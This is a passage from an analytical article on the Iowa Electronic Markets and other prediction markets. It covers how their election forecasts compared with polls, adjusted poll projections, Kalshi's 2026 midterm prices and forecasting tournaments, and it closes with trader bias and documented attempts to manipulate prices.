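A probability forecast is harder to prove wrong than a vote-share forecast. On 29 September 2016 the IEM's price implied a 72.7% chance that Hillary Clinton would win the popular vote, and on the same date in 2020 it implied a 71.8% chance for Joe Biden, and both won it. The implied chances of an upset in the three elections were 27.3%, 28.2% and 14.3%, which add up to about 0.7 expected upsets, and there was one. Three elections are far too few to show whether such probabilities are reliable, but the winner-takes-all prices were not as clearly wrong as the vote-share price.

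### Fitting one forecast to both markets

The vote-share price is a forecast of the average vote share, and the winner-takes-all price is a forecast of the chance of winning. Together, the two prices indicate how uncertain traders are about the margin.

A bell curve shows how this works. If *m* is the expected share in percent and *P* the chance of winning, the standard deviation must be

σ = (*m* − 50) / *z*(*P*),

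where *z*(*P*) is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a probability *P*. For 29 September 2024, *m* is 54.5 and *z*(0.857) is about 1.07, so σ is about 4.2 points. The central 90% of that curve runs from roughly 47.6% to 61.4%, which includes the actual result.

The estimate of σ is sensitive to the prices used. If the expected share was 53.5% and the chance of winning was 87%, σ drops to 3.1 points, so a one-point change in a thinly traded price removes a quarter of the apparent uncertainty.

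The method described in the previous section, which Joyce Berg, John Geweke and Thomas Rietz published in 2010, fits one smooth distribution to the bids and asks in both markets. It does not assume a bell curve or rely on last prices. Gruca and Rietz used it to estimate an 87.0% chance of a Democratic win on 29 September, with a mean share of 53.5% and a median of 53.0%. The waiting orders were compatible with a closer race than the last trade in the vote-share market suggested. In late August, when stale prices were distorting the forecast, the method gave a more believable Democratic lead of 4 to 5 points.

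Dropping the bell curve made a difference after the 27 June debate between Biden and Trump. The Democrat's chance of winning the popular vote had been between 70% and 80% for nearly a year, and it fell to 59% that day. If the vote-share price had been 53%, a bell curve that fits both numbers would need a standard deviation of about 13 points. That is far too wide, since neither party has taken more than 55% of the two-party vote since 1984. A distribution with two humps fits far better. For example, a 59% chance of a share near 56.5% and a 41% chance of one near 48% also gives an average of 53%.

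Gruca and Rietz found two-humped distributions in the real data. The distribution for 27 June has one hump at a fairly comfortable Democratic win and another at a narrow Republican one. Two-humped distributions lasted for nine days while Biden insisted on staying in the race, and they appeared on 19 of the 41 days from 27 June to 6 August. This shape can arise when traders mix two different forecasts. These could plausibly be forecasts for an election with Biden as the nominee and for one with someone else, because the IEM's contracts pay on the party's nominee, whoever that turns out to be. Polls at the time named Biden, and the *New York Times* average had him 3 points behind Trump on 21 July. When Biden withdrew that day, the distribution hardly moved, presumably because traders had already allowed for it.

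This extra detail did not make the forecast accurate. A bell curve with a mean of 53.5% for Harris and an 87% chance that she would win puts the chance of a result as bad for her as the real one at about one in twelve. The method can correct a stale price, but not the opinions behind the bids and asks.

### The IEM and Kalshi in the 2026 midterms

The 2026 midterms let researchers compare the IEM with a much larger exchange. Trading on Kalshi's midterm markets had passed $1.4 billion by election day (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Kalshi's midterm trading tops $1.4 billion*). The IEM's House market held less than $3,000 in late July.

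Gruca and Rietz compared the two exchanges' forecasts and daily price changes before the vote. The Democrats were favorites for the House on both exchanges, but the Senate favorites differed. Miller (2026) reported in *Balance of power latest* that the Democrats won both chambers, so one exchange had the wrong Senate favorite at the time.

They also tested whether one exchange's prices moved first, using a vector autoregression. This is a set of equations that predicts each series from the recent past of all of them. In its simplest form, the equation for the IEM is

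ΔI(*t*) = *a* + *b* ΔI(*t* − 1) + *c* ΔK(*t* − 1) + error,

where ΔI and ΔK are the day's price changes on the IEM and Kalshi. A second equation predicts Kalshi's changes in the same way. If *c* is clearly different from zero, yesterday's move on Kalshi helps to predict today's move on the IEM, and Kalshi leads. A positive *b* means momentum, with rises tending to follow rises, and a negative *b* means reversal. Neither exchange consistently led the other, and the momentum mentioned in the first section appeared only on Kalshi.

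Iowa's prices did not consistently trail Kalshi's by a day, which is impressive for such a small market. But daily data can miss a lead of a few hours. If Kalshi's price jumps in the morning and an Iowa trader copies it after lunch, both changes fall on the same day and neither exchange appears to lead. Both groups of traders were also reading the same polls, so prices would move together even if no trader looked at the other exchange.

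A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between its probability and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that didn't as 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The IEM figures below are the prices at which a trader could have sold and bought, calculated in the previous section. The October figures for Kalshi come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kalshi's KPOW Index Puts Democrats at 90% Odds for House Control* (2026), and the figure for 1 November comes from EconoTimes' *Kalshi Puts Democratic Control of Congress at About 70%* (2026). *Prediction Markets on the Congressional Balance of Power Odds* (Chinn, 2026) put the odds of Democrats winning both chambers on Kalshi and Polymarket at about 3 to 1, or 75%, on the evening before the vote.

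| Outcome, all of which happened | Exchange | Date | Probability | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans lose the Senate | IEM | 5 December 2025 | 2.5% to 40% | 0.36 to 0.95 |
| Democrats win both chambers | IEM | 31 January 2026 | 20.5% to 36% | 0.41 to 0.63 |
| Republicans lose the House | IEM | 21 July 2026 | 79% to 80% | 0.04 |
| Democrats win the House | Kalshi | 20 October 2026 | 90% | 0.01 |
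| Democrats win the Senate | Kalshi | 20 October 2026 | 63% | 0.14 |
| Democrats win both chambers | Kalshi | 1 November 2026 | about 70% | 0.09 |
| Democrats win both chambers | Kalshi and Polymarket | 2 November 2026 | about 75% | 0.06 |

Kalshi's scores are better, but its forecasts were made later, and the last weeks of a campaign resolve a great deal of uncertainty. At the start of 2026 most forecasters thought the Senate was out of the Democrats' reach, so the IEM's January price on a sweep was, if anything, more favorable to the Democrats than the usual view. Kalshi's forecasts on 20 October were 63% for the Senate and 90% for the House, which implies a chance of a sweep between 53% and 63%. Two weeks later its forecast of a sweep had risen to 75%.

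The House forecasts allow the closest comparison between the two exchanges. The IEM price in July and the Kalshi price in October both favored the right party, with scores of 0.04 and 0.01. A gap that small in a single election is almost no evidence about which exchange forecasts better. The Democrats won at least 258 House seats and gained nine in the Senate, but these contracts don't test whether traders foresaw a win of that size, because every forecast in the table would have received the same score if the party had won each chamber by one seat.

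## Are raw polls a fair benchmark?

The IEM's price beat 74% of the polls that Berg and colleagues collected, but the polls measured current opinion, while the price was a forecast of election day. Critics think the comparison is unfair because early leads usually shrink, and adjusting an early poll for this can make it a better forecast.

Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, tested whether raw polls are a fair benchmark, using the same five presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004. They do not dispute the Iowa results, and in their own data the vote-share price was closer to the outcome than the latest poll on 75% of days. Averaging the polls over a week lowered that figure only to 73%, so sampling error wasn't the polls' main problem.

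### Projecting a poll forward

Erikson and Wlezien collected virtually every national presidential poll since 1952. For each of the last 200 days of a campaign, they fitted a straight line to past elections:

*V* = α + β*P*

Here *P* is the incumbent party's share of the two-party vote in the latest poll, minus 50, and *V* is its share in the election, minus 50. The slope β is the fraction of a poll lead that remains on election day. The constant α corrects for the tendency of early polls to understate support for the incumbent party. If polls were perfect forecasts, α would be 0 and β would be 1. β was below 0.4 at 200 days before the vote and rose to about 0.8 by the end of the campaign, while α was generally positive, especially in summer. The forecast for each election uses only data from earlier elections, so the 1988 projections rely on polls from 1952 to 1984.

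Suppose the incumbent leads by 60% to 40% in May, and that β is 0.4 and α is 1. Then *P* is 10, *V* is 0.4 × 10 + 1 = 5, and the projected share is 55%. If the incumbent ends up with 54%, the raw poll is off by 6 points and the projection by 1. A market price of 56 cents would be off by 2 points, which is closer than the poll but not as close as the projection. If the challenger had the same 60–40 lead, the formula would give the challenger only 53%, because α adds a point to the incumbent's share.

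The table shows the average error of each forecast, in points of the two-party vote.

| Election | IEM price | Latest poll, raw | Latest poll, projected | Days on which the price beat the projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 3.93 | 5.55 | 2.86 | 28% |
| 1992 | 5.68 | 7.06 | 4.21 | 25% |
| 1996 | 1.01 | 5.32 | 1.76 | 64% |
| 2000 | 0.84 | 3.08 | 1.16 | 62% |
| 2004 | 0.89 | 1.52 | 0.79 | 41% |
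| All | 2.41 | 4.46 | 2.13 | 45% |

The projection cuts the polls' error by more than half, to slightly less than the market's. Averaging a week of projections reduces the error further, to 1.7 points. That average was closer to the result than the market price was on 63% of days and in every election except 2000.

The IEM had its largest advantage over raw polls early in the campaign, but that was also when it did worst against projected polls, and it caught up with them only near the end. Much of its early advantage therefore came from discounting poll leads, which anyone with a record of past elections could also have done. In 1992 traders also expected a Republican recovery that never came. Erikson and Wlezien suggest that some of them trusted the economist Ray Fair's model, which had a good record and forecast that George H. W. Bush would win 56% of the two-party vote.

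The price could contain information that the polls lack, even if its average error is larger. Erikson and Wlezien tested this by checking whether the incumbent party usually did better than the poll projection when the price was above it, and worse when the price was below it. The price was on the correct side of the projection 58% of the time when the projection used the latest poll, but only 52% when it used the weekly average. Most of the price's extra information seems to have come from traders ignoring unusual polls.

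They also compared polls with the winner-takes-all market, which opened in 1992. They turned each projected share into a chance of winning by putting a bell curve around it. Over four elections, this chance was closer to the outcome than the market price on 87% of days, and its average error was 0.26, against 0.41 for the market price.

That result is less convincing than the one for vote shares, because absolute error rewards exaggeration. If a candidate's true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an average absolute error of 0.42, while a forecast of 100% has an average of only 0.30. Under squared error, the 70% forecast does better, with 0.21 against 0.30. Rothschild (2009), in *Forecasting Elections*, makes this point about absolute error and relies on squared error instead. In 1996 and 2004, the poll projections were much more confident than the traders, and the candidates they favored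 won, so some of the projections' advantage may be luck.

### The Iowa authors' reply

Berg and colleagues used raw polls because they wanted evidence that would apply where nobody has a long history of surveys to learn from. A company launching a new kind of product has no record of how early surveys compared with sales in similar launches, so it can't estimate β. Its alternative to a market is the raw survey. This is a good reason to care about the raw comparison, but it doesn't apply to presidential elections, for which both researchers and traders had decades of polls.

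They also pointed out that election forecasters disagreed on how to adjust polls. Researchers who can choose among many methods might pick the one that supports their conclusion. But Erikson and Wlezien used a straight-line adjustment based only on data from earlier elections, and they expected a more refined model to increase the polls' advantage. One workable adjustment is enough to show that raw polls understate how well polls can forecast elections.

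Berg and colleagues' remaining reason was that newspapers print raw polls and the public relies on them. Pollsters have reported unadjusted results since a commission recommended it after investigating their failure in the 1948 election. The description of newspapers and the public was fair in January 2008, when Berg and colleagues circulated their draft. Two months later, Nate Silver launched FiveThirtyEight, a website that averaged and adjusted polls and published each candidate's chance of winning, so readers no longer had to adjust the polls themselves.

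The 74% figure therefore shows that the IEM price was a better guide than the latest published poll, but not that traders knew more than a careful reader could learn from the polls. The same limit applies to *How to Forecast an Election*, in which Vaughan Williams and Reade (2014) compared 19,277 polls from 394 American elections with prices from the IEM and the betting exchanges Betfair and Intrade. They found the markets more accurate at predicting outcomes, but their comparison used individual polls without projecting them forward.

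Erikson and Wlezien adjusted the polls but not the prices because, they argue, a price is already a forecast of election day. They also tried shrinking the prices, estimating the correction for each election from the other four. The projected polls were still closer to the result on 64% of days and in four of the five elections.

Erikson and Wlezien's later paper, *Markets vs. polls as election predictors* (2012), compared presidential betting before and after opinion polls arrived. Betting prices were far better predictors in the years without polls, and once polls existed, prices added no predictive information beyond the polls. Bettors seem to have been useful at gathering scattered information about voters when nobody else was collecting it.

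### The favorite-longshot bias

Four winner-takes-all markets were too few to settle the argument. Gelman (2008), a blog post, gives the economist Justin Wolfers's account of a friendly bet with Erikson. Wolfers proposed using state-level polls and markets from 2004 and 2008, which would provide around 100 contests. He guessed that the markets would beat even adjusted polls, and Erikson guessed the opposite. Rothschild, who was Wolfers's doctoral student, then made a comparison of this kind for 2008, using Intrade prices for 50 state-level presidential contests and 24 Senate races over the last 130 days of the campaign.

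Rothschild argued that a fair test should correct the known faults of both polls and market prices. Prices have a favorite-longshot bias, meaning that bettors tend to pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones. A trader who thinks a candidate has a 95% chance of winning and buys at 94 cents ties up that money for two months for an expected profit of one cent, which fees can exceed. Rothschild estimated that such a trader on Intrade would bid only about 85 cents. Some people also enjoy a small bet with a large possible prize, which raises the price of longshots.

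To correct the bias, he used a formula that other researchers had estimated from presidential betting between 1880 and 2004:

probability = Φ(1.64 × Φ⁻¹(price))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts the price into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, and Φ converts the result back into a probability. A price of 85 cents is 1.04 standard deviations above the middle. Multiplying by 1.64 gives 1.70, which corresponds to about 96%. A price of 60 cents becomes 66%, 10 cents becomes about 2%, and 50 cents stays at 50%.

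Intrade's uncorrected prices were slightly less accurate on average than FiveThirtyEight's forecasts. In the presidential contests, the corrected prices were more accurate than both FiveThirtyEight's forecasts and Rothschild's own adjusted-poll forecast. The difference was statistically significant until mid-September and small after that. In the Senate races, the corrected prices were not clearly more accurate than either one.

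Rothschild also tested whether each source contained information that the other lacked, by using both to predict the winners. Adding Intrade's prices to FiveThirtyEight's forecast improved the prediction, but he could not show that adding the forecast to the prices did. This result is better evidence of a market's value than a comparison with raw polls. It also contradicts Erikson and Wlezien's finding that prices contain little beyond the polls, though for a different exchange and a different year.

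Rothschild's presidential poll adjustment used only the elections of 2000 and 2004, while the price correction used more than a century of betting. With a longer history, the polls might have done better. On the other hand, he improved on Erikson and Wlezien's method by using the trend in the polls instead of the latest poll. Relying on the latest poll had made the estimated chance of winning swing by 30 or 40 points from day to day in some races.

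### Do Iowa's prices match how often events happen?

*Longshots, overconfidence and efficiency on the Iowa Electronic Market* (Berg and Rietz, 2019) compares the prices of winner-takes-all contracts with how often those contracts paid. If prices are accurate probabilities, about 20 of every 100 contracts trading at 20 cents should pay. The favorite-longshot bias would make fewer than 20 pay. Overconfident traders would push prices too far toward $0 or $1, so more than 20 would pay.

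They found no longshot bias on the IEM, and no sign of overconfidence shortly before a market settled. At intermediate horizons, overconfident traders may have distorted prices. Erikson and Wlezien concluded the opposite from the IEM's presidential markets, where they thought traders overvalued longshots. But they judged prices against chances they had calculated from polls, in only four elections, and not by how often longshots won.

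The IEM charges no commissions and has a $500 limit, so there is also less reason to expect the bias there. Applying Intrade's correction to an IEM price could therefore make the price less accurate. In September 2024, for example, the correction would have raised Kamala Harris's chance of winning the popular vote from 85.7% to 96%, and she lost it.

Checking probabilities against frequencies takes many elections. In 20 independent elections where the favorite trades at 85 cents, about 17 favorites should win if the price is right, and 19 if their true chance is 95%. Chance alone typically changes the number of wins by one or two, so 20 elections could easily fail to distinguish the two cases. Twenty presidential elections take 80 years, so researchers have to combine different kinds of markets to get a large enough sample, and the combined result may not hold for presidential markets.

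### Many forecasts, few elections

The comparison with polls is also limited by the small number of elections. Erikson and Wlezien calculated that a trader who followed their weekly projections in the vote-share market had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing money. They acknowledge in a note that the calculation treats each day as a separate event, although all the days come from five elections.

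The results are more modest when each election counts as one observation. The weekly projections beat the vote-share price in four of five elections, and a fair coin would do at least that well 19% of the time. Adjusted polls beat the winner-takes-all price in all four elections, which a coin would do 6% of the time. The IEM beat raw polls in all five elections, which a coin would do 3% of the time. So the evidence that the IEM beat raw polls is somewhat stronger than the evidence that adjusted polls beat the IEM, even though the second comparison is fairer.

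State races add less information than their number suggests, because a national swing or a common polling mistake affects many of them at once. If every pair of *n* races has errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent races. With Rothschild's 74 races and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three. With a correlation of 0.05, it is about 16. In 2008, seven of the nine races that candidates won by five points or less went to the Democrat or the party out of power, which suggests that the errors did have a common cause. Rothschild himself treats his margins of error as the smallest they could be.

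The 2024 election is another case where the polls were more accurate than the IEM. The *New York Times* average had Harris at 51.6% at the end of September. A projection with no constant and a slope of 0.7, which is plausible five weeks before an election, lowers that to 51.1%. This reduces the polls' error only from 2.3 points to 1.9, while the IEM's vote-share price was off by 5.3 points.

The 2026 midterms are harder to use, because the IEM's contracts were on control of Congress and national polls measure votes. A fair comparison would need a model that turns polls into seats, and the result would depend partly on how accurate that model was. Even a good comparison would add only one election to the evidence, because the Democrats' gains in the House and Senate were part of the same national swing.

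### Asking people for probabilities

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking people directly how likely an event is, on subjects with many more outcomes than elections. Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010) did this for American football in *Prediction Without Markets*. They compared two sets of people's forecasts with the betting markets and with a simple model based on home advantage and the two teams' recent records. For the first set, they paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, three cents per prediction regardless of accuracy, and averaged the answers of those who said they were confident. The second set came from an online contest with cash prizes for accurate probabilities.

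| Method | Typical error in the probability that the home team wins |
|---|---|
| Las Vegas betting market | 0.46 |
| TradeSports exchange | 0.46 |
| Contest participants | 0.47 |
| Recent win-loss record | 0.47 |
| Confident Mechanical Turk workers | 0.47 |
| Same home advantage for every game | 0.49 |

Error here is the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so a forecaster who always said 50% would have an error of 0.50. The markets were the most accurate, but only slightly. In predicting the margin of victory, the contest participants did about 1% worse than the markets and the win-loss model about 3% worse. A similar model matched the accuracy of the Las Vegas market over 19,633 baseball games. For the opening revenue of 97 films, a model using the number of screens and web searches had an error 6% larger than that of the Hollywood Stock Exchange,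 a play-money market.

Football games are hard to predict because the league tries to keep its teams evenly matched. But the gap stayed small when Goel and colleagues looked only at games between winning and losing teams. A more serious problem is that different people produced the forecasts and the prices. Football fans also see betting odds regularly, so some contest participants may have been repeating the market's forecast.

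Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, removed the difference between the two groups by getting both kinds of forecast from the same people. In a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, the organisers randomly assigned 535 volunteers to an order-book market with questions on world affairs, such as whether China would seize a disputed shoal by a certain date. Each trader had to state the probability of the event, from 0 to 100, before placing an order, so the stated beliefs and the market price were based on the same information at the same time.

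The scores below cover 113 questions. Each score is the sum of the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so a forecast of 50% scores 0.5, twice its score on the scale used for the midterm forecasts above. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| Last market price | 0.227 |
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Only the most recent 20% of beliefs | 0.249 |
| Also giving more weight to people with good records | 0.217 |
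| Also moving the result away from 50% | 0.210 |
| Average of the price and the final belief forecast | 0.210 |

The last adjustment to the beliefs replaces the average *p* with *p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), which raises 70% to about 84%. A group's average tends to be too cautious because each person knows only part of what the group knows. Dana and colleagues chose these adjustments using earlier data. The same treatment did not improve the market's prices, which fits Berg and Rietz's finding that a market need not have a longshot bias.

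The average of the traders' stated beliefs was much less accurate than the market price. After the full set of adjustments, the beliefs were slightly more accurate than the price, though the difference was not statistically significant. Combining the beliefs with the price was significantly more accurate than using the price alone, and did better on 85% of the questions. The traders evidently knew things that the price did not reflect. Stated beliefs had the greatest advantage when the gap between bid and ask was wide or the answer was months away. In the last part of the time a question was open, the price was slightly more accurate.

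This does not show that a survey could replace the market. Traders saw the current price before stating their beliefs, so their answers probably drew on it. They also traded for status and a fixed gift card, and might have tried harder to correct the price if they had stood to make real money.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports more results from the same tournament, including an experiment that Atanasov and others published in 2017. The experiment compared an order-book market with prediction polls, in which people state probabilities, are scored for accuracy and can update their answers. The polls were more accurate overall. Polls in which teams worked together did better than the market when the answer was months away, and about as well in the final weeks.

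The newer study also tested whether it matters more who makes the forecasts or how researchers collect them. It used 136 questions from the tournament's fourth season. The elite forecasters, whom the organisers called superforecasters, had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season. This time the market used an automated market maker.

| Forecasters | Market score | Prediction poll score |
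|---|---|---|
| Elite (122 in the market, 139 in the poll) | 0.173 | 0.156 |
| Others (404 in the market, 430 in the poll) | 0.215 | 0.203 |

Choosing elite forecasters improved the score by about 0.045, while using a poll instead of a market produced a statistically insignificant improvement of about 0.015. Even a simple average of the elite forecasters' answers beat the larger group's fully adjusted forecast by 15%.

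The comparison between market and poll is less clean here than in Dana and colleagues' experiment. Poll participants worked in teams and could share information, while traders worked alone. Many of the elite forecasters also chose which system to join, and 85 of the 107 who had elite status the season before went to the polls. These differences are unlikely to explain the elite groups' advantage, which was large and appeared in both systems. But identifying elite forecasters took thousands of participants and hundreds of questions over several years, and a market on a single presidential election has no comparable way to select its traders before it opens.

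## Who sets the prices on the Iowa markets, and can one trader distort them?

The IEM accepts anyone who opens an account, whereas a forecasting tournament can pick out good forecasters over several seasons. IEM traders are not a representative sample of voters, and many bet in line with their party preference, so a price that reflected their average opinion could easily be wrong. Yet on the eve of the 1988 election, prices implied that George H. W. Bush would beat Michael Dukakis by 8.1 points in the two-candidate vote, and he won by 7.9.

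### Trading on party preference

Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues (1992), in *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market*, matched the 1988 trading records with surveys of the traders. On an average day of trading, Bush's supporters as a group bought a net 1.12 Bush contracts and sold a net 2.26 Dukakis contracts, while Dukakis's supporters bought a net 2.01 Dukakis contracts and sold a net 1.59 Bush contracts. A few large accounts did not produce this pattern, since on a typical day 62% of the Bush supporters who traded Bush contracts were net buyers of them, as were 68% of the Dukakis supporters who traded Dukakis contracts.

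Traders also disagreed about the news and traded on their opinions. After the third debate, 78% of Bush's supporters thought he had won, compared with 20% of Dukakis's supporters. After the first debate, those who thought Bush had won raised his share of their holdings by 4.8 percentage points, and those who thought Dukakis had won cut it by 4.0 points.

Forsythe, Rietz and Ross (1999), in *Wishes, expectations and actions*, found the same tendency in a Canadian market on the 1993 federal election. Supporters of the New Democratic Party kept 17.4% of their holdings in its contracts, compared with 4.9% for traders as a whole. Progressive Conservative supporters kept 31.5% in their party's contracts, compared with 9.7% for all traders. The paper attributes such trading partly to the false-consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their views. Some traders may instead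 have bought their own party's contracts because they enjoyed owning them, which would affect demand in the same way.

### The marginal-trader hypothesis

Forsythe and his co-authors on the 1988 study argued that these traders could produce an accurate price because marginal traders set the price, while surveys of bias describe the average trader. Marginal traders make offers close to the current price, so they trade when it moves a little.

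Suppose a Bush contract is really worth 53 cents. Bush enthusiasts will pay up to 60 cents for it, and Dukakis enthusiasts will sell it for anything above 46. An unbiased trader who bids 52.5 cents and asks 53.5 can sell to the first group and buy from the second. The price stays near 53 cents whichever group trades more, until she runs out of money or contracts. On this account, a few such traders are enough to keep the price near the contract's real value, however many partisans there are.

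Forsythe and colleagues looked for marginal traders in the last three weeks of the campaign. They counted a trader as marginal if, on at least three days, he either ended the day with an open offer within two cents of the last price or had an offer accepted by another trader. Only 22 of the 192 traders qualified. They had invested $56 each on average, against $21 for the others, and their median annualised return was 9.6%, against zero. All 22 were men, but their party loyalties, education and income were much like everyone else's.

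The table shows average net purchases per trading day for the two groups. The gap is the difference between the two sets of supporters, which would be zero if party preference had no effect.

| Traders | Contract | Bush supporters | Dukakis supporters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Bush | +0.10 | −0.49 | 0.59 |
| Marginal | Dukakis | −2.21 | +0.26 | 2.47 |
| Others | Bush | +1.18 | −1.49 | 2.67 |
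| Others | Dukakis | −0.84 | +2.11 | 2.95 |

The gaps are statistically significant for the other traders but not for the marginal ones, and the paper concludes that marginal traders showed no bias. That conclusion is too strong. In Dukakis contracts, the marginal traders' gap was nearly as large as the other traders', but it fell short of significance because such a small group's purchases varied a great deal from day to day. The evidence that marginal traders were less biased comes almost entirely from the Bush contracts.

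The higher returns are also ambiguous, because a trader who buys at his own bid and sells at his own ask earns the spread even if he knows nothing special about the election.

Another test has the same weakness. On 52 of 64 days without a large price change, marginal traders sold Bush contracts as the price rose or bought them as it fell. Forsythe and colleagues took this as a sign that marginal traders could tell real news from noise. But posted offers produce this pattern automatically. When buyers push the price up by accepting the waiting asks, the traders who posted those asks sell as the price rises.

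### Who makes the mistakes

In *Suckers Are Born but Markets Are Made*, Oliven and Rietz (2004) studied a kind of mistake that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the candidates. In the 1992 presidential vote-share market, they compared price takers, who accept waiting offers, with price makers, who post new best offers. They call the price makers "market makers", but these are ordinary traders, not automated market makers.

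The mistake is to overlook the bundle route. If the bid for Bush is 50 cents and the ask for Clinton is 40, a trader can sell a Bush contract directly for 50 cents, or buy a Clinton contract and return the pair for $1, which nets her 60 cents. A price taker who accepts the 50 cents makes this mistake, and so does a price maker who offers to sell at 50 cents when she could get 60 immediately.

An early draft (1995) of Oliven and Rietz's *Suckers are Born but Markets are Made* reports that price takers accepted a worse price than was available in 37.7% of 2,039 accepted offers, while price makers posted one in only 5.39% of 3,674 new best offers. The average mistake cost the price taker about 10 cents and exposed the price maker to a loss of about 7 cents. Traders with more experience, education and financial knowledge made fewer mistakes. Those from richer families made more, perhaps because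 a few cents mattered less to them.

The pattern still held when Gruca and Rietz repeated the analysis on the 2020 winner-takes-all market, using the same definitions. The rates were 40.9% for price takers and 4.1% for price makers.

Part of the difference comes from the roles themselves. Suppose a contract's ask is 60 cents, its best bid is 50, and the bundle route costs 57. Buying at the ask is a mistake, but posting a new bid is a mistake only if the bid is above 57. A trader who never checked the bundle price would therefore make fewer mistakes as a price maker. The two roles also don't correspond to two kinds of trader. In 2020, 125 of the 211 traders who posted new best bids posted at least one that was worse than the price already available.

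The result is still reassuring for a market in which traders post the quotes. A careless trader can trade only at a price someone else has offered, and those offers seldom conflict with one another. But consistent prices can be wrong, as the IEM's vote-share forecast was in 2024.

### Could the hypothesis be wrong?

The marginal-trader hypothesis is hard to refute because researchers can explain an accurate price by saying that unbiased traders set it, and an inaccurate one by saying that there were too few of them. The 2024 miss could mean that the market lacked unbiased traders or that the most active ones favored the Democrats, and prices alone are not enough to tell which.

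To avoid circular reasoning, Forsythe and colleagues defined marginal traders by their orders and not by the accuracy of the price, but they left out one person who met the definition. He had sold all his Bush and Dukakis contracts and bought Jesse Jackson contracts, which were by then worthless, to "send a message to Jesse". The exclusion is understandable, but his case shows that a trader can help set prices for reasons unrelated to the forecast.

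They considered three other explanations for the market's accuracy. Luck seemed unlikely, since all but one of their next seven election markets also forecast well. Traders did not appear to be copying the polls, since from September onward, surprises in new polls had no detectable effect on the price. They also rejected the idea that the biases of the two camps cancelled out, because Bush's supporters held only 49.7% of the market's value by election day, too little to match his share of the vote.

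But traders' biases can cancel even if their money isn't divided in the same proportions as the vote. Suppose Bush's supporters expect him to get 57% and Dukakis's supporters expect Bush to get 51%. With equal money on each side, the average is 54%, almost exactly Bush's share of the two-candidate vote, even though every trader is biased.

A laboratory experiment in the 1999 paper by Forsythe and colleagues tested what happens when all traders want the same outcome. Ten people traded Blue certificates, with a 30% chance of paying 1,000 units of play currency, and Green ones, with a 70% chance. In some rounds, everyone would also receive a prize if a particular color won, regardless of how they had traded. Compared with the last round without a prize, the price of the certificate linked to the prize rose in nine cases out of ten, by an average of 85 units. No unbiased minority of traders cancelled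 the increase. However, prices for both colors tended to rise together, so the normalised price of Blue rose only from 34.0% to 35.7%.

The same laboratory markets also lacked the arbitrage that keeps Iowa's prices consistent. A pair of certificates was certain to pay 1,000 units but usually traded for a total of 1,200 to 1,300. Across four sessions, traders had an average of about 92 chances per session to profit from this without risk, and they took one. These were short sessions with ten recruits, so they provide little evidence of how often arbitrageurs appear in a market open to the public for months, but they show that a market can operate without them.

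A better test would identify marginal traders early in many markets, measure their bias, and check whether markets with less biased marginal traders forecast better. According to the 1999 paper, nobody had tested the hypothesis directly.

### Attempts to push the price

Deliberately moving a price tests a narrower claim, that other traders will correct a price moved without good reason. Rhode and Strumpf (2006) ran such a test in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, making a planned series of random investments on the IEM during the 2000 presidential election. These came to about 2% of all trading. Because the trades were random, they contained no information about the election, so any lasting effect on the price would have been a distortion.

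The IEM had two markets on the same election, one on vote shares and one on the winner. Rhode and Strumpf sometimes traded to move prices in both markets and sometimes in only one, so that the other served as a comparison. Their trades moved prices sharply at first, but prices usually returned to their earlier level within a few hours. When they targeted only one market, prices in the other barely changed. If traders had mistaken the purchases for news, they would have had reason to change their prices in both.

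They also examined two episodes from 2004 on TradeSports, a commercial exchange based in Dublin, in which a small group of traders apparently tried to make George W. Bush look weaker. The table lists these with the Iowa cases, including a burst of buying in the 2020 market that Gruca and Rietz describe.

| Market and date | Trading | Immediate effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEM, 2000 | Random purchases and sales | Large price changes | Usually a few hours |
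| TradeSports, 13 September 2004 | Heavy selling over 14 minutes | Bush fell 13 points | About 45 minutes after the selling ended |
| TradeSports, 15 October 2004 | Heavy selling over 3 minutes | Bush fell from 54 to 10 | About 3 minutes after the selling ended |
| IEM, 15 October 2020 | 18 purchase orders in 20 minutes | Democrat rose from 78.2 to 85 cents | Within 2 hours |
| IEM, 28 August 2024 | Bids up to 10 cents above the market | Emptied one queue of bids | Quotes recovered, but last prices stayed stale into early September |

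The 2020 buyer ordered 16.7 million contracts but got only 637, for about $512. Two hours later someone was offering the same contract for 77.7 cents, less than the buyer had first paid. His motive is unknown. He may have been trying to influence the forecast, or been very confident and careless about the quantity.

The seller on TradeSports in October 2004 would have lost more than 10% of the money by buying the contracts back immediately. But the episode cost only about $20,000 and was covered in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. For someone who wants attention, a brief distortion may be enough. The effect of such publicity on votes is less clear. In the University of Iowa's *New study looks at why it's difficult to manipulate prices* (2013), Joyce Berg and Thomas Rietz note that political scientists disagree on whether an apparent lead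 helps or hurts a candidate.

### What happened on 28 August 2024

Berg and Rietz say the IEM resists manipulation because of its $500 limit and bundle arbitrage. But arbitrage only makes prices consistent with each other. To bring a price back to its earlier level, someone must also think it is wrong and trade against it.

Gruca and Rietz report that during the 2024 election, one trader bid for large quantities of the Democratic contract at up to 10 cents above the current price. The bids used up the waiting asks and left the sum of the two best bids above $1. Other traders quickly profited by selling both contracts, until no bids for the Republican contract remained. The article's main text uses the codes of the winner-takes-all contracts, but a note places the bids in the vote-share market, where the stale prices appeared.

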